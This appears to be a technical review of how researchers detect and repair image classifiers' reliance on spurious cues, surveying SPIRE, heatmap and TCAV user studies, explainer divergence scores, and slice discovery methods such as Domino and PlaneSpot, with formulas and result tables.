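An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), tested models that flag unusual inputs, such as images of damaged products. It compared the models' heatmaps with marks showing which pixels were abnormal. Every model was at least sometimes right for the wrong reason, and each made its own kind of mistake. Because their mistakes differed, combining the models reduced the problem and improved the results. Combining models would probably help less with the horse tag, because models trained on the same photos could all learn the same cue.

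### Removing objects and counting changed predictions

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photos to test a fault they had already found. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SPIRE, a method that edits photos to search for faults. SPIRE needs images in which people have outlined each object, such as those in the COCO photo collection.

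Their main example is a neural network that detects tennis rackets. In COCO, 99% of the training photos with a racket also contain a person, compared with 54% of all training photos. The network found 86.6% of the rackets in photos with people but only 41.2% of those in photos without people. SPIRE takes photos that contain both, covers the people but leaves the racket, and counts how often the network's answer changes:

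$$\text{Change rate}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq f(x_{-S})\big]$$

Here *B* is the set of photos containing both objects, *f* is the network's yes-or-no answer about rackets, and *x<sub>−S</sub>* is the photo with the people covered. The change rate was 63%. A network that relied only on the racket would have given the same answer nearly every time.

A heatmap for one of these photos suggested that the network was not using the person. But the network failed to detect the racket once the person was removed, and it detected a racket after Plumb and colleagues removed the racket and left the person. The heatmap came from a form of sensitivity analysis, so LRP might have done better. With the change rate, nobody has to guess what a coloured patch means. It also makes the hypothesis easy to refute, because a low rate would have counted against it.

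The researchers calculated the change rate for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 pairs with a rate of at least 40%. A person can then decide which of these pairs are faults. Some of the pairs would have been hard to guess from the data. For example, people are no more common in photos with toothbrushes than in other photos, but the network relied on people to detect toothbrushes. It also treated cats as evidence against ties. Cats appear in 1% of photos with ties and 4% of all photos.

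A network doesn't always rely on a strong correlation in its training data. Plumb and colleagues built training sets in which they controlled how often two objects appeared together. For 5 of the 13 pairs they tried, the network lost little or no accuracy on balanced data even when the training correlation was nearly perfect. A developer who looked only for correlations in the data would therefore flag some that the network doesn't use and miss some real faults.

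SPIRE can test only cues that someone has labelled or can locate automatically. It would not have found the copyright tag, because copyright tags are not among COCO's labelled objects. SpRAy doesn't need labelled cues, but someone has to interpret its clusters. The two methods could be combined by using SpRAy to find a possible cue, then editing that cue in images and counting how often the predictions change to measure how much the model relies on it.

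### Artefacts from editing images

When a grey box covers a person, some answers may change because of the box, which is a strange object and may hide other useful parts of the scene. The accuracy figures for rackets avoid this problem because they come from unedited photos. But rackets without people may simply be harder to see, as collapsed lungs without drains might have been. The two results support each other because the same error is unlikely to explain both.

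Editing can cause more trouble when developers use the edited images for training. If they add only racket photos in which the people are covered, every grey box appears with a racket, and the network can learn to treat grey boxes as evidence of rackets. SPIRE avoids this by also covering rackets in photos where the people stay. Plumb and colleagues illustrate the method with a set of 200 images:

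| Contents | Original images | After SPIRE adds edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

After the change, a person and a grey box are each equally likely to appear with or without a racket. This doesn't work for datasets where the two objects rarely appear together. The procedure still balances the objects, but every image with something removed lacks the target object and every image with something added contains it.

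On the full COCO collection, the repair had a small effect. Plumb and colleagues found that average precision rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on a balanced version of the test, in which the misleading object is no help. On the ordinary test it fell from 64.1 to 63.7, as one would expect after removing a cue that works there. The gap between how well the network found objects with and without the misleading object shrank by only 14.2% on average. The network also improved from 38.9 to 41.3 on a separate collection of photos that it had not been trained on, which showed objects in unusual settings.

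The repair worked much better in a test with only one fault. A network meant to distinguish runways from streets relied on aeroplanes, and covering them changed its answer for 50.7% of runway photos. Retraining raised its balanced score from 48.9 to 83.2 but lowered its ordinary score from 95.0 to 92.8.

In a third test, the network classified skin lesions as cancerous or not, and had learned to rely on brightly coloured stickers in some of the photos. Nobody had outlined the stickers, so the researchers used an automatic method to find them. The balanced score rose from 71.0 to 76.4. There were too few photos of cancerous lesions with stickers to test the network properly, so the researchers also used edited photos for part of the test. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the network learning to handle the edits.

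## A hospital tag that users were not told about

Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't know about the copyright tag when they began examining horse heatmaps, but they were experts, and many of the horse photos showed it. A developer with less experience or less helpful images might miss such a cue. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag printed on some of the images, and nobody has told her. They tested whether three common kinds of explanation would help someone in her position and concluded that none reliably would, although some of their numbers can be interpreted differently.

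### Planting a tag, a stripe or a blur

To plant the faults, the team used three image collections: X-rays of children's hands, which the models sorted into five stages of bone development; knee X-rays, which the models graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis; and photos of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they tied one class to one cue, either a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to hand X-rays from the pre-puberty class, so that a network could learn to treat it as a sign of that stage.

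They then measured how strongly each network relied on the cue with a spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f)=P\big[\,f(x_{+c})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\,\big]$$

Here *f(x)* is the class that the network predicts for an image *x* without the cue, *x<sub>+c</sub>* is the same image with cue *c* added, and *j* is the class tied to the cue. The score is the share of images not already predicted as *j* whose prediction changes to *j* when the cue is added. For example, if a network predicts a stage other than pre-puberty for 200 hand X-rays, and adding the tag changes 180 of those predictions to pre-puberty, its score is 0.90.

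Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The results therefore apply to networks that rely on a cue almost completely or hardly at all, whereas many real faults probably involve partial reliance.

### Heatmaps, concepts and training examples

All three kinds of explanation are post hoc, meaning that they are calculated after the model has been trained. The first kind, feature attribution, produces heatmaps, and the team tested four versions of it. The gradient is a form of sensitivity analysis, and SmoothGrad averages it over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and discards negative signals.

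Concept activation measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names. The team used a version called TCAV. To test for the tag, a user collects X-rays that have one. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activity on these images from its activity on other images. The classifier's weights form the concept activation vector, *v*, which points in the direction that corresponds to "more tag". The sensitivity of class *k* to the concept is

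$$S_k(x)=\nabla_h f_k\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where *h(x)* is the activity at one layer and *f<sub>k</sub>* is the network's score for class *k*. In an invented case with only two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "more tag" would raise the score for class *k*. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared the planted cues with six concepts that radiologists use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. They trained each linear classifier 100 times to avoid mistaking a chance result for a real one.

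The remaining method ranks the training images by their influence on the model's result for one test image. An influence function estimates how the loss on the test image, which measures the model's error, would change if a training image counted slightly more:

$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the test image, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the training image, ℓ is the loss, θ represents the model's parameters, and *H* describes how the training loss curves as those parameters change. A negative value means extra weight on the training image would reduce the loss on the test image. If the method returns mostly tagged training X-rays for a tagged test X-ray, a user might suspect the tag. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) recounts that in 2017 Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels and showed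 that influence functions could also help find the wrong ones.

Influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues trained linear models to imitate each network and calculated the estimates on those. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs.

### Three measures of a useful explanation

The team compared explanations in three ways:

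| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | A spurious model's explanation of an image with the cue, and an ideal explanation that marks only the cue | The method reveals the cue if the user looks at the right image |
| Cause for concern | A spurious and a normal model's explanations of an image without the cue | The spurious model looks normal, so the user gets no warning |
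| False alarm | A normal and a spurious model's explanations of an image with the cue | The normal model looks as if it relies on the cue |

For heatmaps, they measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two images of random noise. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

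| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

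With the tag, the heatmaps matched the ideal explanation fairly well. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 on dog photos, but three of the four methods scored only about 0.5 on knee X-rays. With the blur, no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three collections. A user who already suspected a blurred background would have struggled to confirm it from a heatmap.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps give no warning when the cue is unknown. That fits the scores for guided backpropagation, but the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag across the three collections, which is weak similarity on the team's scale. The spurious and normal models' heatmaps therefore apparently differed. The difference might still be useless to the engineer, who has only one model and doesn't know what a normal model's heatmap would look like. Heatmaps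 from two normal models might also differ just as much, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

The false alarms are more worrying. The team also compared the normal models' heatmaps with the ideal explanation for a spurious model. On dog photos with a tag, gradient heatmaps scored 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for spurious models. By this measure, the models that ignored the tag appeared to rely on it slightly more than the models that used it.

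TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the spurious models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the team tested each as a concept, but it missed the blur. When the team tested only the ordinary hand concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. This doesn't prove the scores were the same, but a user would have had no reason to investigate. A related method, ACE, looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

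The influence rankings responded to all three cues, including the blur, when the team started from a test image that contained the cue. But a common check of such rankings made the spurious models look better. The check measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class, on the assumption that a sound model should have a high share. The share rose for spurious models, presumably because every training image with the cue was in one class.

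### What 200 users recommended

The team also ran a user study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. Each participant judged models that classified dog breeds, rating how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, the model's predictions alone. The median ratings were:

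| Display | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants clearly rejected the spurious models only when they had been warned about cues and saw TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues report this success only for visible cues.

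The explanations may still have affected the participants who got no warning. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating was one point lower for spurious models than for normal ones, while the control ratings didn't change. The team marks the ratings that unwarned participants gave with explanations as statistically significant. These participants seem to have become less confident in the spurious models without being sure that something was wrong. Influential training images lowered the rating of normal models too, so they didn't help people tell the two kinds of model apart.

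A median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure, and a participant could give a low rating without having found the cue. We also can't infer from these results how a radiologist would do with hand X-rays, since the participants judged dogs and about a quarter of them were new to machine learning.

### An earlier test with a known fault

Three of the four researchers had contributed to a more favourable result two years earlier. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network labelled sky as bird and bamboo as dog 97% of the time.

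The researchers compared the heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal one that marked only the background. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the similarity index, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient target, which weighted the ideal heatmap by each method's own heatmap of the background alone. The researchers concluded that heatmaps could reveal this fault.

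They also asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to rate whether dog-breed models were ready to sell. In the spurious model's training data, each breed had its own background, such as snow or a canyon, and the participants saw photos with those backgrounds. The median rating was 2 with heatmaps from the gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with those from integrated gradients. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the model.

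Participants were firmer about a model trained on random labels, rating it 1 or 2, mostly because it named the wrong breeds. The heatmaps had little influence on their ratings. In a separate test on birds and dogs, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. An image's heatmap looked much the same whether the network had learned from the right label or the wrong one, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99.

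On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored highest on known tags, but also on cause for concern and false alarms. Another of the 2020 tests helps explain these results. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a trained network's upper layers with random numbers, one layer at a time, and the guided backpropagation heatmaps hardly changed. A method that produces similar heatmaps for a trained network and a partly random one is also likely to produce similar heatmaps for a spurious model and a normal one.

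The 2020 and 2022 results are compatible because they mostly concern different tasks. In 2020, the researchers knew about the background and examined images that contained it. The known-signal measure in 2022 repeats that test with a tag and again gives fairly good scores. The discouraging results come from users who didn't know what to look for, and from cues that are hard to see. To check a suspicion about the tag with a heatmap, a user has to pick a tagged image and make the heatmap for the class tied to the tag. TCAV requires collecting tagged images, and influence functions require starting from one. The background fault was also easier to notice than the tag, which is small, because a heatmap that marks the snow instead of the dog looks wrong to almost anyone.

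A user might still find a tag by chance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. If the engineer's test images included tags, she could notice one in a heatmap, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses. The cause-for-concern measure applies to the harder case where none of her images has a tag.

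### Replacing the user with a classifier

The explanations could contain signs of a fault that people don't recognise. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the user with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it is spurious or normal. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on unseen models, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

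They first showed that the 2022 similarity measures can be hard to interpret. They made artificial heatmaps, some ideal and some random noise. The ideal ones marked the cue for spurious models and the object for normal models. The known-signal score was 1.000 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.965 for the noise, and the cause-for-concern scores were 0.991 and 0.996. The divergence score separated the two clearly, at 0.823 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.512 for the noise.

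The method has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of explanations from spurious and normal models, and the loss measured in bits, a perfectly trained classifier would have a loss of

$$\ell = 1-D_{JS}(P_{\text{normal}},P_{\text{spurious}})$$

where *D<sub>JS</sub>*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers rarely came close enough to perfect for this to work, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

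They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. They used integrated gradients for the heatmaps, and their methods for ranking training examples and extracting concepts differed from those in the 2022 study.

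| Images and cue | Heatmaps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that had no cue and belonged to classes unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a fault in those heatmaps, but they didn't run a user study to check whether others could. On the older cause-for-concern measure, the similarity of the two kinds of heatmap on 3dshapes was 0.81 to 0.85, which would suggest that the heatmaps would be of little use to a user.

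These results are consistent with the 2022 user study. The heatmaps contained information about the fault, but extracting it took a classifier trained on labelled explanations from 140 models, and an engineer has no such training.

### Whether a clean comparison model exists

The engineer can't easily copy this method, because she has one suspect model and no normal model to compare it with. To train a normal one, she would need data without the cue, which is hard to get when she doesn't know what the cue is. If she had such data, she could skip the heatmaps and check whether the suspect model's accuracy fell on it.

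She would also need many models, and training 200 medical image models takes far more compute than training 200 small networks on simple shapes. More importantly, Cardozo and colleagues built a separate set of models for each cue. The classifier wasn't told which test models had learned the cue, but it had trained on other models that had. A practical detector would have to recognise reliance on cues that were absent from its training, which their main experiments didn't test. Even a successful detector would only show that a model probably relied on some spurious cue. It wouldn't identify the tag, so the engineer would have no hypothesis to test and nothing specific to repair.

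She might instead compare models trained at different hospitals, which are unlikely to use the same tag. But the hospitals would also differ in their patients, machines and labelling, and any of these differences could change the heatmaps.

### Newer user studies

No direct replication of the 200-person study seems to have appeared by October 2026, but some newer work tests the assumption that an accurate explanation leads to understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Highlighting on each graph was meant to show which part the AI had used. The researchers generated both the graphs and the AI's decisions, so they could set the highlighting's overlap with the correct region at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's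 decisions on 20 more without it.

People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some participants whose predictions were accurate described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. In debugging, such a person might sense that a model was unreliable but blame the wrong cue. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so studies that rely on ratings call for caution. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, had 65 graduate students rate heatmaps for sufficiency and trust, but those ratings don't show whether the students could have found a fault.

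The success of TCAV with informed users may not extend to other concept-based methods. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* reports a study of 240 people who tried to identify which attributes of artificial images a model relied on. People who only compared images and the model's predictions did better than people who saw concept-based explanations. In a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants were given an explanation of spurious correlations, with an example, before they were asked to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant to a model's task.

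### Searching for cues that nobody has named

Many newer detection methods still start from a known cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines influence rankings with heatmaps to show which part of a training image affected a prediction. The researchers tested whether it finds shortcuts on photos of ships to which they had added a patch. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps which parts of an image a model uses as evidence, but it works with sensitive attributes that are already known. *Mask of Truth* describes the same limitation in medical imaging, where methods for detecting bias often need someone to identify or label the bias first.

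Other methods find possible cues for a person to check. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, look for sounds that recur in the parts of recordings a classifier relied on. They tested the method with and without planted correlations and found, for example, a model that used laughter to detect applause. As with the clustering of horse heatmaps, the user doesn't have to guess the cue but still has to recognise that laughter is the wrong evidence.

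*UNMASK* (2026) searches for cues in text classifiers by writing candidate patterns as rules that a program can check on every training example. It splits the examples into two parts and evaluates each rule on both, so that a pattern found by chance in one part is likely to fail in the other. It also discards rules that predict the label poorly, and rules that cover so many examples that they probably describe the class itself. This last filter could wrongly discard a cue that appears in nearly every example of a class, as the hospital tag did in the planted X-rays, because the cue could look like part of the class's definition.

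## Domino and 1,235 tests with known failures

Slice discovery methods also look for faults that nobody has named, but they do it by finding groups of examples, called slices, where a model's mistakes are concentrated. In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino, which also describes each slice in words. They tested it on 1,235 trained models with planted faults. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the slice's exact name in 35% of settings.

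### Images and phrases in one space

Domino's first step is to embed the images in a space that also contains text. For ordinary photos it uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training works on batches of matched pairs and pushes each image's embedding towards its own text and away from the other texts in the batch. For image *i* in a batch of *N* pairs, the loss is

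$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/t)}$$

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between image *i* and text *j*, and *t* sets how strongly differences in similarity count. If a batch has only two pairs and an image's values of *s*/*t* are 2 for its own text and 0 for the other, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A matching loss compares each text with all the images. After training, a photo of an empty sky should lie close to the phrase "a photo of sky".

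CLIP was trained on few X-rays and no brain recordings, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and on electroencephalograms (EEGs) with neurologists' reports. In each case the embedding comes from a separate network, so Domino needs only the predictions of the model under test, not access to its internal activity.

### Grouping by error as well as appearance

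If Domino grouped photos only by appearance, it would put the sky photos that a bird classifier gets right in the same group as those it gets wrong. One possible fix is to add the model's loss to the embedding as an extra number. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often failed, probably because the embedding's many other numbers outweighed the loss.

Domino instead fits an error-aware mixture model. An ordinary Gaussian mixture treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points, each with its own centre and spread. Domino's version also gives each cloud a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. It looks for the clouds that maximise

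$$\sum_i\log\sum_j \pi_j\,N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,\big[\,p_j(y_i)\,q_j(\hat y_i)\,\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>* and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* are the embedding, true label and predicted label of example *i*. For cloud *j*, π<sub>*j*</sub> is its share of the data, *N* is a bell-shaped density with centre μ<sub>*j*</sub> and spread Σ<sub>*j*</sub>, and *p<sub>j</sub>* and *q<sub>j</sub>* are its mixes of labels and predictions. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each cloud and using those estimates to adjust the clouds. The weight γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding.

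Eyuboglu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier trained on photos in which birds usually appear against the sky. The classifier wrongly detects birds in photos of empty sky. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one cloud contains photos of birds in flight, where "bird" makes up 95% of both the labels and the predictions. An equally large cloud contains photos of empty sky, where "bird" makes up 5% of the labels but 90% of the predictions. The classifier predicts "bird" for a new photo of empty sky, whose embedding is three times as probable under the first cloud as under the second.

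With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, so the photo is three times as likely to be grouped with the birds in flight as with the empty skies. With γ = 1, the birds in flight score 3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.14, and the empty skies score 1 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86, so the photo is six times as likely to be grouped with the empty skies.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. A small γ would often leave the labels and predictions with little influence, because the embedding can have 128 numbers even after Domino shortens it, and each contributes to the probability. The researchers advise users to lower γ if the groups look incoherent, and to raise it if the model does well on them.

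Domino fits 25 clouds and scores each by adding up, over the classes, the absolute differences between the mix of predictions and the mix of labels. It keeps the clouds with the highest scores. The empty skies score |0.90 − 0.05| + |0.10 − 0.95| = 1.70, and the birds in flight score 0. A cloud with as many missed birds as false alarms would also score 0, even if every prediction in it were wrong. Domino makes such clouds less likely by starting each one from a single type of outcome, such as false alarms.

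### Choosing a description

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. The most common class among the misclassified sky photos is "no bird". Subtracting that class's average removes what these photos share with other photos without birds, such as those of streets and kitchens, so the result should point towards "sky".

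Domino can only produce descriptions from a list of phrases that someone prepares in advance. For the ImageNet photos, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the list by putting "a photo of" before each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For medical data, they used physicians' reports.

### How the benchmark plants faults

The benchmark covers three causes of failure. The table shows how Eyuboglu and colleagues created each one and how many trained models they tested in each domain:

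| Slice type | Change to the data | Range | Photos | Chest X-rays | EEGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | One subclass makes up a small share of its class | 1% to 10% | 177 | 15 | 10 |
| Correlation | The label is correlated with another property | 0.2 to 0.8 | 520 | 176 | 10 |
| Noisy label | One subclass has wrong labels | 1% to 30% | 287 | 30 | 10 |

The photos came from ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photos with 40 labelled attributes. The EEG models had to detect seizures in 12-second recordings.

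The team created a correlation by choosing which examples to keep. To get 1,000 photos in which half the people wear neckties, half wear glasses and the correlation between the two is 0.8, they would keep 450 photos of people with both, 450 with neither, 50 with only a necktie and 50 with only glasses. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues describe a necktie detector trained on a larger sample with this correlation. It correctly classified 99.1% of people without neckties overall, but only about half of those who wore glasses.

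A trained model counted as a test only if it was at least 10 points less accurate on the planted slice than elsewhere. Trained models can also have accidental faults, and a method gets no credit for finding them, so Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested 1,603 synthetic models. In these, a program rather than a neural network draws each prediction at random, with a lower chance of being right inside the planted slice. In the photo tests, the synthetic models were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it. Errors outside the slice are random, so they probably don't form another coherent group that a method could find.

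### Precision-at-10 and success

A slice discovery method ranks examples by how strongly they belong to each slice it returns. Precision-at-10 is the share of the top ten that come from the planted slice:

$$P_{10}(S,\hat S)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[x_{(r)}\in S]$$

Here *S* is the planted slice, *Ŝ* is the returned slice and *x*<sub>(*r*)</sub> is the example at rank *r* in *Ŝ*. For each planted slice, the benchmark uses the best score among all the returned slices. With the necktie detector, the top ten images in one of Domino's slices all showed people with glasses and no necktie, so the score was 1.0. Domino's descriptions also matched the planted slice.

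Eyuboglu and colleagues count a test as a success if, for every planted slice, some returned slice has a precision above a threshold β. They don't state the value of β behind the 36% figure, so it is hard to compare with success rates from other studies. They do report average precision-at-10. These are the results for synthetic models, with Domino's mixture model applied to two kinds of embedding:

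| Domain | Embedding trained with text | Best embedding trained without text |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 0.570 | about 0.48 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.765 | 0.695 |
| EEGs | 0.697 | 0.532 |

Text helped less consistently for trained models. On photos, CLIP did no better than BiT, a large network trained on images alone. Both beat the trained model's own internal activity by nearly 15 points, although the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. Their advantage may therefore have come mostly from being larger networks trained on more data. Domino still needs text to produce descriptions.

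On photos, Domino's top-ranked phrase contained the name of the planted slice or a synonym in 41.0% of the correlation tests, 39.0% of the noisy-label tests and 34.7% of the rare-subclass tests. The name was among the top ten phrases in 55.4%, 48.7% and 57.4%, respectively. These planted slices had names because they came from labelled categories, but a natural fault may not have a common one-word name.

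### GEORGE, Spotlight and a simple alternative

GEORGE and Spotlight were two of the earlier methods in the comparison. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, designed GEORGE to both find and repair models' faults. It clusters the examples of each class by the model's internal activity, then trains a new model to minimise the loss on whichever cluster has the highest average loss. On four image tasks, this reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by an average of 22%, compared with 51% when the same kind of training used the true subclass labels.

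They use the model's own activity because its predictions depend on nothing else. If two subclasses of a class had the same distribution of activity, the model would be equally accurate on both, so if its accuracy differs, the activity must differ at least a little. The difference in activity may still be too small for clustering to detect, and Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often missed small groups.

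Spotlight looks for one region at a time where the loss is high. It comes from *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) and solves

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{with}\quad k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i k_i\ge S$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of an example, ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is its loss, and μ and τ set the centre and width of the spotlight. The minimum size *S* stops the spotlight from shrinking to a few of the worst mistakes. After finding one region, the method reduces the losses there and searches again.

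D'Eon and colleagues ran the method on a model trained to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. The method found a group of reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently rated as negative because it had trained only on English. The individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, so reading those alone would have taught a developer little about the model.

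Eyuboglu and colleagues gave all the methods the same embeddings to compare how they form groups. On rare and noisy-label slices in photos, Domino's average precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. But on correlation slices, Domino lost to a simple baseline that sorts examples by true and predicted label, so all the false alarms form one group and all the misses another. This works because a necktie detector that relies on glasses makes most of its false alarms on people with glasses and no necktie. Correlation slices made up 706 of the 1,235 tests, so a developer may have little need for a sophisticated method on more than half of the benchmark.

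### Varying the number and complexity of faults

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduces SpotCheck, a test in which the researchers know every fault in the model. SpotCheck draws simple images with squares, rectangles, circles and text, and a neural network learns to tell whether an image contains a square. The researchers planted one to three faults in each network. For each fault, they reversed the labels of all training images with a particular combination of five to seven features, such as a small orange square with a striped circle on a grey background. The trained networks were wrong on nearly all images with these combinations and about 99% accurate on other images.

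SpotCheck's scoring is stricter than precision-at-10. A returned group counts towards a fault only if at least 80% of its images belong to that fault. A fault is discovered only if the groups that count towards it together cover enough of its images. The discovery rate is the share of faults discovered. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no fault.

The same researchers also built PlaneSpot. It compresses the tested model's internal activity to two numbers per image, adds the model's confidence and fits a Gaussian mixture. They compared it with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow, an older method that groups images with a decision tree:

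| Method | Drawn shapes: discovery | Drawn shapes: false discovery | COCO photos: discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Discovery rates were much lower on photos, even though the researchers scored those tests more leniently. All four methods also found a smaller share of the faults when a model had more of them. This matters because most earlier tests planted only one fault per model, and a model trained without planted faults may have many. Faults defined by more features were harder for all four methods to find on photos, and for all but Spotlight on the drawn shapes. On the drawn shapes, every method also had trouble with faults that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

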